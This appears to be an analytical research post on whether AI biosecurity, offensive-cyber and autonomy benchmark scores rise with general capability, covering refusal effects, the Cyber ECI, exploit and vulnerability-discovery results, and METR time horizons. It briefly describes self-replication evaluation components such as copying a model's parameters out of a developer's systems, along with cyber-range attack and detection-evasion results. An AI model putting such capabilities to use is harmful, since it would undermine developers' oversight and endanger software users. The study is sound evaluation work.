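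For individual benchmarks, SecureBio usually gives refusal-corrected scores, which leave out the questions a model refused to answer. This avoids treating a refusal as ignorance, but the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the refused ones. For example, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the HPCT and scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the rest.

A simple calculation shows how much uncertainty refusals add. If a model refuses a share f of the questions and answers a share a of the others correctly, then the share of the whole test it could answer correctly lies between

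a(1 − f) and a(1 − f) + f

GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of WCB and scored 57.2% on the rest. Its ability on the full test therefore lies between 48%, if it would have failed every question it refused, and 64%, if it would have got them all right. The pre-release GPT-5.5 refused 4.9%, which gives a range of 51% to 56%. Because the ranges overlap, we can't tell from these scores which model knew more. The range widens with the share of questions refused, so for a model that refuses 90% of a test, it is 90 points wide.

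Refusals can also be hard to classify. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 on ABLE, a set of protein-design tasks, the model sometimes wrote that it could not help but still supplied part of the solution. Refusal-corrected scoring discards those attempts, including the partial solutions.

The better remedy is to test a "railfree" version of the model, which has neither safety filters nor learned refusals. Turning off the filters alone may not be enough, because the model may still have learned to refuse. SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training.

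On Advanced Screening Evasion, a more demanding screening test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% without safeguards, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. Every version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its full public safeguards refused the whole test. SecureBio tested the same underlying GPT-6.2 Astra model with and without safeguards, so a researcher who counted refusals as failures would wrongly conclude that one of the most capable models available had no ability at this task.

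Refusals affect the correlation more because developers train their models to refuse at different rates. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on 542 prompts, some dangerous and some benign. Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%. The highest rates came from a few highly capable closed models, while every open-weight model refused less than half. Raw biology scores will therefore tend to understate the biological capability of the strongest closed models most, which weakens the correlation with general capability and may reverse it among the most capable models.

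A model's refusals can also change after release. SecureBio found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused nearly 30% more of the dangerous prompts after Google added a filter. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of benign prompts to 57% in early November. Two evaluators could therefore test the same public model a month apart and get different raw scores, even though its knowledge hadn't changed.

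### Do higher scores mean more help in a laboratory?

A small experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that at least one computer-based skill carries over to a real laboratory. They had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the code for a laboratory robot, using photographs of the equipment and the instructions for a commercial kit. A person loaded the code and passed any error messages back to the model. All three attempts assembled the intended DNA. The model did better than it had in simulation, perhaps because in the laboratory it had to keep correcting the code until it ran.

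In that experiment the robot did the handling, whereas in the trial by Hong and colleagues, 153 novices did it themselves, on tasks based on a virology workflow. Those with AI models completed the core sequence no more often than those with the internet alone. The 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 9 percentage points worse with models to 6 points better. This rules out a dramatic improvement, but a smaller one that is still useful remains possible.

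Results on the separate tasks were slightly more favourable. Pooling them gives an estimated 1.4-fold improvement for novices with models, but the interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, is still consistent with no effect. Cell culture showed the clearest sign of a benefit.

Models from the same period already scored well above virologists on the VCT, yet they helped novices little in the lab. A common explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the feel for an experiment that people acquire only by doing it. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and also found a more basic problem, which was that the models often gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments or the wrong way to assemble them.

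This is consistent with the VCT scores, even though o3 scored about twice as high as the specialists. Its score was 43.8%, so it still got more than half of the questions wrong. Comparing a model with experts on very hard questions can make the model look more dependable than it is.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that advice had become more accurate by 2026, which supports the objection that the trial tested models that are now well out of date. The best VCT score has risen by about 17 points since o3.

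Scores can also rise for some time before models give more practical help. Suppose an experiment depends on five separate decisions, and a novice follows the model's advice on all of them. If each piece of advice has a 44% chance of being right, the novice gets all five right less than 2% of the time. That rises to only 8% when each has a 61% chance, but to 59% when each has a 90% chance. Real novices can notice mistakes and try again, so these numbers are only an illustration. But where one error can ruin the result, trials may find almost no benefit for a long time as scores rise, and then a large benefit soon afterwards.

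The same argument does not establish when the change would happen, and better advice would not remove every physical obstacle. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far biosecurity evaluations are from estimating real-world risk. The gap is widest for evaluations done entirely on a computer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices outperformed experts on three of the four computer-based benchmarks that had an expert comparison, but they did not have to do laboratory work such as keeping a cell culture alive.

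People with training may benefit sooner than novices, since they can already handle the equipment and are more likely to spot bad advice. SecureBio's biologists tested GPT-5.6 Sol by hand and judged that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, although the experts still had to direct the work because the model's judgement was limited. A trial restricted to novices would not detect this help.

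## Do offensive cyber scores rise with general capability?

In Ren and colleagues' 2024 data, general capability predicted models' knowledge of cybersecurity much better than their success at exploiting vulnerable programs, perhaps only because they so rarely succeeded. Models now succeed often enough for their scores to be informative, and Epoch AI combines these scores in the Cyber ECI.

### How the Cyber ECI works

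The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so to build the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI first adds 34 of them and runs its older least-squares fit on the combined set. Its other domain indices don't include this step. Epoch AI then re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone, as it does for mathematics.

To calculate the 90% interval, Epoch AI uses 200 versions of the joint fit, each based on a random resampling of the data. For each version, it redraws a model's cyber results ten times and estimates the model's capability again each time, giving 2,000 estimates. Their spread measures how much the model's Cyber ECI depends on which tests it was given.

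The two indices share very few test items, but the joint fit uses one capability per model to explain both kinds of result, which hides any advantage that all models share. Suppose every model is 10 points better at cyber tasks than its general capability suggests, and a cyber benchmark has a true difficulty of 160. A model with a general capability of 150 would then score 50%. To match that score, the fit sets the benchmark's difficulty at 150, so the model's re-estimated cyber ability is also 150 instead of the true 160.

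A milder form of this problem affects new benchmarks with few results. The fit sets such a benchmark's difficulty so that those few models' cyber scores match their general capability as closely as possible, which pulls the two indices together. Like the other domain indices, the Cyber ECI therefore can't show whether cyber capability across the whole field has moved ahead of general capability. Epoch AI's documentation doesn't include a correlation between the two indices, and the joint fit would somewhat inflate any such correlation.

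### Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber trend

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too capable at cyber offence for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected partners, who used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber tests.

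Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) addressed the dispute in June with a Cyber ECI built from about fifteen benchmarks. It compared each new model's score with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the true difference between the two models could be small.

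The general frontier advances by about 14 ECI points a year, and the scaling gives the Cyber ECI the same pace. At that rate, 7 months corresponds to roughly 8 points, with an interval of about 3.5 to 15.

Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym and ExploitBench, which use real flaws in software such as browsers; Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, which uses flawed contracts on a blockchain; and two cyber ranges run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an AI agent must complete a long attack. Some of the fifteen benchmarks count a single attempt at each task and others count the best of 8 or 16, but this matters little because the fit gives each benchmark its own difficulty. Giving models unequal token budgets on the same benchmark would matter more, so almost all the AISI range results Epoch AI used came from runs with 100 million tokens.

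A month earlier, Point Estimate's blog post *How good is Mythos?* had estimated a much smaller lead for Mythos Preview. It fitted a trend to each cyber benchmark separately and took the median across benchmarks, which put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. The 90th percentile for Mythos Preview was 2.6 months, below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

The analyses disagree partly because they used results from different versions of Claude Mythos. Several early evaluations, including AISI's first, tested an internal checkpoint, a version saved before training had finished. This checkpoint performed very similarly to GPT-5.5. On AISI's first range, The Last Ones, it completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. The version that Anthropic gave its partners was stronger. In May, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities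 advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that this version completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a harder range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would show a gap as large as 6 to 2 about one time in six. The success on Cooling Tower is further evidence of a real difference, but Epoch AI could not include it because AISI had not published the average number of steps completed.

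The difference was also hard to see on benchmarks where scores were already close to the maximum. With a slope of 0.15, the same 8-point lead could mean scores of 99% and 95% on an easy benchmark but 61% and 32% on a hard one. Harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared only after the first comparisons.

The disagreement is sharpest over CyberGym, a test in which a model receives descriptions of 1,507 past flaws and must make the affected programs crash. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Point Estimate treated CyberGym as a good test with room for higher scores, and called the near-tie the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspected that the test was essentially saturated. Some descriptions are too vague to identify the intended flaw, and models may crash a program through a different flaw, which does not count.

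Later results favour Epoch AI's reading. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%. But on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. CyberGym has probably stopped measuring the difference between these models, since such different models all score about 84% on it.

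Point Estimate's caution about cost still applies. GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper per token than Mythos Preview, so a comparison at equal spending could favour GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's 7-month figure reflects what Mythos Preview could do with a generous budget.

### Were these models equally far ahead in general?

Mythos Preview's 7-month lead in cyber departs from its general capability only if its general lead was smaller. Point Estimate used Anthropic's published results and Epoch AI's code to calculate a general ECI of about 160.4 for the model. That is 1 month ahead of the general trend, with a range from 1 month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing one flawed programming benchmark and adding a few others raised the estimate to 161.5, about 2 months ahead. On these figures, Mythos Preview was 5 or 6 months further ahead in cyber than in general capability.

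The smaller general lead is the better comparison because, like Epoch AI's cyber trend, it is measured against models from several companies. Anthropic's own version of the index put the model 5 to 7 months ahead in general capability, which would leave almost no departure to explain, but that trend includes only Anthropic's models.

GPT-5.5 was also further ahead on cyber than on general capability. Epoch AI put it about 8 points above GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or near 158, and ProPakistani, a news site, gives an ECI of 160 for the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro. If Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models is extended to April 2026, the expected top score is about 160. GPT-5.5 was therefore on or slightly below the general trend but about 3 months ahead of the cyber trend.

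Models from two companies moved ahead in cyber within weeks of each other, so something peculiar to Anthropic's training is probably not the whole explanation. AISI found both models well above its earlier trends in cyber ability, but could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend. If they did, the models are "months ahead of trend" partly because the old trend is out of date.

Mythos 5 followed in June, with a much smaller change from Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas, so Fable 5's general ECI of 161 can be used for both. That is about the same as the estimates for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5's cyber results were modestly better. It scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview.

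### Exploiting known flaws and finding new ones

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then work out how to exploit it. The Cyber ECI mostly measures exploitation, because many of its benchmarks give the model the flaw's location or a description of it. The large jump in the index is therefore mainly evidence about exploitation. Anthropic drew the same distinction from its internal tests. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview's exploit development a step change and say it concerned them more than the model's ability to find complex flaws.

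Epoch AI found no unsaturated public benchmark for vulnerability discovery, so it counted publicly disclosed flaws instead. High- and critical-severity disclosures from 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. In June the total reached about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026). Project Glasswing reports more than 10,000 serious flaws in all, many not yet disclosed individually.

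These counts depend on how hard people search as well as on how good the model is. A 262% rise means 3.6 times the baseline, and organisations would get the same rise by searching 3.6 times as much code with tools no better than before, if flaws were equally common in it. Searching did increase a lot, since Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models and OpenAI funded a similar effort. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to run an older and a newer model on the same code with the same budget.

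The curl project, which maintains a widely used library for transferring data, comes fairly close to such a test. People had audited its code heavily, reportedly with several AI scanners, before Mythos Preview examined it. The model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced kinds of problems than earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. However, code that people have searched so thoroughly may have few flaws left, in which case the test can't distinguish good models from excellent ones.

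Other evidence suggests the skill was already widespread. The security start-up AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than searching a whole program for it. Z.ai lists 2,436 flaws it found in 269 open-source projects, even though its model, GLM-5.3, is well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

Project Glasswing's partners were more impressed than the curl maintainer. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, although the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said frontier models had done a year of security testing in under three weeks. The partners received free credits, so they were not neutral judges, and their specific observations are more useful than their general praise. Cloudflare, like the curl maintainers, noticed few false alarms. Both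 Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks said the model could combine minor flaws into serious attacks, which helped them decide what to fix first. These advantages probably come partly from the model's ability to exploit flaws, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

One private test suggests that models are getting better at finding flaws. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz benchmark, a model has to find flaws before it can exploit them, and the lowest level of success is triggering a crash. Mythos 5 reached that level 80% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%. These gains are real but much less dramatic than the rise in disclosures. Evaluators have also started to score finding and exploiting flaws separately. *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) describes a new index from the consultancy Booz Allen that has a distinct score for finding vulnerabilities.

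### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made a similar jump with only a small gain in general capability. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives it a general ECI of 166, against 162 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis, in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), scored both models 61 on its own general index. OpenAI classified Astra's cyber abilities as "Critical" under its safety framework.

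The logistic curve behind the ECI offers a way to judge whether 4 points of general capability could produce such large cyber gains. If a benchmark measured only general capability, two models' scores, p₁ and p₂, and their capabilities, C₁ and C₂, would determine its slope:

α = [ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))] / (C₂ − C₁)

A required slope far above 0.21 suggests that the model gained more on the test than its general capability predicts, since even ARC-AGI, a fairly steep benchmark, has a slope of 0.21.

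| Cyber test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Slope needed for a 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, flaws from June–August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% | 0.60 |
| SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 88.0% | 0.44 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 0.34 |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% | 0.31 |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | 0.13 |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 79.1% | 85.4% | 0.11 |

The CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber results come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, an outside security firm that worked with OpenAI. The other results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI ran its exploit tests without the safeguards that make the public version refuse advanced cyber tasks, so refusals should distort these scores much less than they distort many biology scores.

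On four of the six tests, Astra improved more than a 4-point rise in ECI would normally produce, while its gains on ExploitGym and SEC-Bench Pro were about as large as expected. Some ExploitGym flaws are probably impossible to exploit in the way the test requires, so Epoch AI treats 65% as the highest possible score. That ceiling raises the required slope to 0.19, which is still ordinary. The ECI values are also uncertain. If the true gap in general capability were 8 points instead of 4, every slope in the table would halve, and only the result on recent flaws would remain well above ARC-AGI's slope.

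Astra's result on the newer ExploitBench set is also the least likely to come from memory. The original set uses older flaws, which models may have read about in training. Astra scored 100% on it, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. To test for recall, OpenAI built the newer set from flaws of the previous three months. Astra's lead was larger on that set, so recall of published flaws is a poor explanation for the lead.

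Astra also made large gains outside cyber. In OpenAI's results, it rose from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific tasks at a command line, and from 83.0% to 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. By the same calculation, these gains would need slopes of 0.46 and 0.53. The model gained only 1.4 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 0.4 on LifeSciBench, a biology test. The 4-point rise in the ECI is an average of very uneven progress, and cyber was one of several fields where Astra improved quickly.

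Astra's results are also better evidence of an ability to discover flaws than Mythos Preview's were. Irregular's FrontierCyber consists of 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and Astra found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that the older model had missed. Because both models faced the same challenges, an increase in the amount of code examined cannot explain the difference. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

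Some cyber skills did not improve. In Irregular's shorter exercises, success at vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for Astra, but success at evading detection was 51% for Sol and 52% for Astra. An average over all the exercises would have hidden this difference.

Even with harder tests, the newest models are already difficult to tell apart. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger defences than earlier ranges and no deliberately planted route to success. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but both Astra models solved it in every completed run, so the range doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports the same problem with cyber tests more widely.

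### How well does general capability predict cyber scores?

The answer depends on the general index. Four recent models have an ECI, a score on the Artificial Analysis index and a result on ExploitGym:

| Model | General ECI | Artificial Analysis index | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 61.2 | 42.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 65.7 | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 60.9 | 30.3% |
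| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 62.1 | 28.4% |

The ECI and ExploitGym rank the four models in the same order, a rank correlation of 1. The rank correlation between ExploitGym and the Artificial Analysis index is 0. Each figure is weak evidence alone, because two random rankings of four models have a 1 in 24 chance of matching, and only 0.1 percentage points separate Fable 5.1 from GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym. But a study of frontier models could report a strong link or none, depending on which reputable general index it used.

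On CyScenarioBench, another cyber test, a higher ECI did not come with a higher score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27% and Mythos 5 scored 36.7%, although GPT-5.6 Sol's general ECI is one point higher than that of Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular, which developed the test, that scores from different companies are comparable, so differences in set-up are less likely to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower.

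Over periods of a year or more, general capability and cyber scores have risen together, and a model's general ECI is a reasonable guide to its cyber ability. It is a poor guide when comparing models released within a few months of one another. Mythos Preview's extra lead in cyber is 5 or 6 months, or about 6 ECI points. Lee reports smaller gaps for GPT-6 Astra, which was 4 points above its general ECI in mathematics and 2 points below it in software engineering. A developer that used only general capability to decide when to begin serious cyber testing could therefore start about half a year late, or nearly a year late at the upper end of Epoch AI's interval for Mythos Preview.

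## Do autonomy scores rise with general capability?

Most autonomy evaluations use software tasks such as the bug reports in SWE-bench, partly because a computer can check the result. A smaller group covers AI research. RE-Bench, for example, gives an agent machine-learning engineering problems, such as repairing a language model after someone has scrambled the numbers that represent its words. A score of 1 matches the expert baseline.

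Other tests measure self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running. Evaluators usually test the component skills separately. RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, includes tasks on getting money and computing power, copying a model's parameters out of a developer's systems, and keeping a copy running on a new machine.

METR's software tasks provide by far the most data on how autonomy relates to general capability.

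### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which its predicted success rate is 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR first works out how long each task takes a human. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. The suite METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, only 31 of which take eight hours or more.

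The model then attempts each task about six times, using a scaffold, which is a program that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. Each attempt passes or fails, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the ECI's curve with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on human working times, while Epoch AI estimates it from the models' own scores.

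According to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.81, so the curve predicts 66% success on a one-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, so the 50% figure is not its chance of success on every two-hour task.

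METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster recently. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, although *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable on its task suite.

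In November, METR published results on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

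A few tasks can change these numbers a lot. When METR (2026) left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%. The human completion times are also noisy. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people changed horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount would also not affect the correlation between log horizon and general capability.

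### Time horizon and the ECI

When Epoch AI launched the ECI in late 2025, a gain of 5 points seemed to go with roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI. Data that Epoch AI published for models up to December 2025 make it possible to check this. These are some of the models with both figures:

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 5 minutes |
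| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 19 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 146 | 39 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146 | 2 hours 2 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 4 hours 49 minutes |

Across the 26 matched models, the Pearson correlation between the ECI and the logarithm of the horizon is about 0.94. The logarithm is appropriate because horizons grow by multiples. On the best-fitting line, the horizon doubles with every 4.8 ECI points, very close to Epoch AI's rule of thumb.

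Adjusting for release date lowers the correlation to about 0.82, so release date does not explain most of it. Among the 16 models released in 2025, the correlation is also about 0.82, and the line is almost as steep, with a doubling for every 4.7 ECI points. However, some of the correlation reflects overlap between the tests, because the ECI includes software engineering benchmarks and METR's suite consists largely of software tasks.

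Despite this strong correlation, the line's predictions are typically off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same ECI, but Sonnet's horizon is three times as long. All nine Anthropic models in the data have longer horizons than the line predicts, by a factor of 1.5 on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's is less than half the prediction. Epoch AI's principal component analysis also found a borderline second component that sets Claude models apart. Anthropic may have put more effort into training its models for long coding tasks, which would raise their horizons more than their general scores. For some models, ECI and horizon were also measured with different reasoning settings, which may explain part of the scatter.

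The rule still seems to hold approximately. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI is rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 to 4 months would double once for every 4.2 to 4.7 points. GPT-6 Astra, with an ECI of 166, offers a rougher check. The line fitted to the 2023–2025 models predicts a horizon of about 28 hours at that score. The model's horizon is given as "about a working week", or about 40 hours, which is within the line's typical error, though that figure is loose and METR has changed its tasks.

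The number of ECI points per doubling of the time horizon may not be constant. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used a more flexible analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling should then require fewer ECI points at short horizons. Epoch AI's data fit this prediction, with 3.8 points per doubling for models below an ECI of 137 and 4.6 for those above, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

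Progress on the ECI may also have sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a METR finding that Anthropic's progress on the index has been about twice as fast since October 2025. If time horizons have not sped up as much, each doubling of the horizon now corresponds to a gain of more than 5 ECI points.

### Predicting agent scores from ordinary benchmarks

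A correlation fitted to existing models can overstate how well general capability predicts autonomy scores, so predicting the scores of models left out of the fit is more informative. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) did this for agent tasks.

The study used scores from 77 open base models in 21 families on ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in those scores, and the first three for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, but some families were much more capable than others at the same compute.

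Base models make poor agents, so for the agent tests Ruan and colleagues calculated the same kind of components for chat models, including closed ones such as GPT-4. They then fitted a curve from the three components to each agent benchmark:

predicted score = k / (1 + exp(−(w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + w₃S₃ + a)))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's scores on the components, the w's are their weights, a shifts the curve, and k is a ceiling between 0.8 and 1. The two benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, each combine various multi-step tasks. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves without the best 10% of models on each benchmark, then predicted those models' scores.

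The predictions for the left-out models were accurate, even though those models scored more than 10 points higher than any used in the fit. Ruan and colleagues translated the weights back into the original benchmarks and found that programming mattered a great deal for both agent tests. This supports the idea that autonomy comes from abilities that ordinary benchmarks already measure.

The test was small, though. The best 10% of models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The curve also uses three components, so its success doesn't show that a single general index would have predicted the scores equally well. Kearns's objection that such components mostly stand in for model size applies here too. Size separated the models of 2023 far better than it separates those of 2026, so the same method might do worse today.

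### Forecasts from early 2025

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to predict agent scores before the models existed. They compared six methods. Two went straight from release date or training compute to a benchmark score. The other four first used date or compute to predict a general score, and then used that to predict the benchmark:

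general score = c × (date or log compute) + d

benchmark score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × general score + f)))

The general score was either the first principal component or a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, the public voting leaderboard now called LMArena.

To test the methods, Pimpale and colleagues divided 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error (the root of the average squared error) in predicting the best models' scores, in percentage points:

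| General score used | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using release date to forecast a general score, and then using that score to forecast benchmark scores, was more accurate than forecasting benchmark scores directly from release date. In a separate comparison across all the models, the first principal component alone predicted benchmark scores with an error of 6.8 points, compared with 14.6 for release date alone. General capability therefore carried a lot of information about benchmark scores that release date did not.

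The backtest used six ordinary benchmarks, such as GPQA and a mathematics test, but no agent benchmarks. Some of its test periods were only about two months long. Forecasts of agent-task scores a year ahead may therefore be off by more than 8 or 10 points.

For the forecasts themselves, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and the Chatbot Arena rating, because nearly every leading model had one. They made a low forecast from models in a simple scaffold and a high one that added the best public results:

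| Benchmark | January 2026, low | January 2026, high | Central date for a strong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.73 | none | 1.0 in December 2026 |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench come from the high forecasts.

The high forecast for SWE-bench Verified predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. A commenter on tdo's post gave the best score as 75% in August 2025, and Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. One possible reason is that the fitted curve rises towards 100%, whereas scores on a benchmark with some faulty tasks level off before that.

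The RE-Bench forecast was probably too slow. METR's time-horizon suite includes five RE-Bench tasks, scored as pass or fail. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed between 86% and 100%. If a pass means roughly expert-level work, models reached that level about ten months before the central forecast, though within its 95% interval of August 2025 to May 2033.

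Cotra's forecast of time horizons also turned out too low. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and by November the best models had reached about a working week. She started from the long-run trend by date, which underestimates progress whenever the pace increases.

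### Why agent forecasts are fragile

The same model can get very different scores in different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. That 29-point gap is larger than any error in the backtest. The better scaffolds often included prompts written for that benchmark, so they may not help as much on other tasks. METR reduces the problem by using a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, but the results then partly reflect how good that choice was.

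The budget for each run also affects forecasts. Pimpale and colleagues stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens, while almost all the AISI cyber-range results that Epoch AI analyzed came from runs with 100 million tokens. A model trained to work for longer will gain more from a larger budget, so a forecast based on short runs of older models can miss much of the improvement. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative for this reason.

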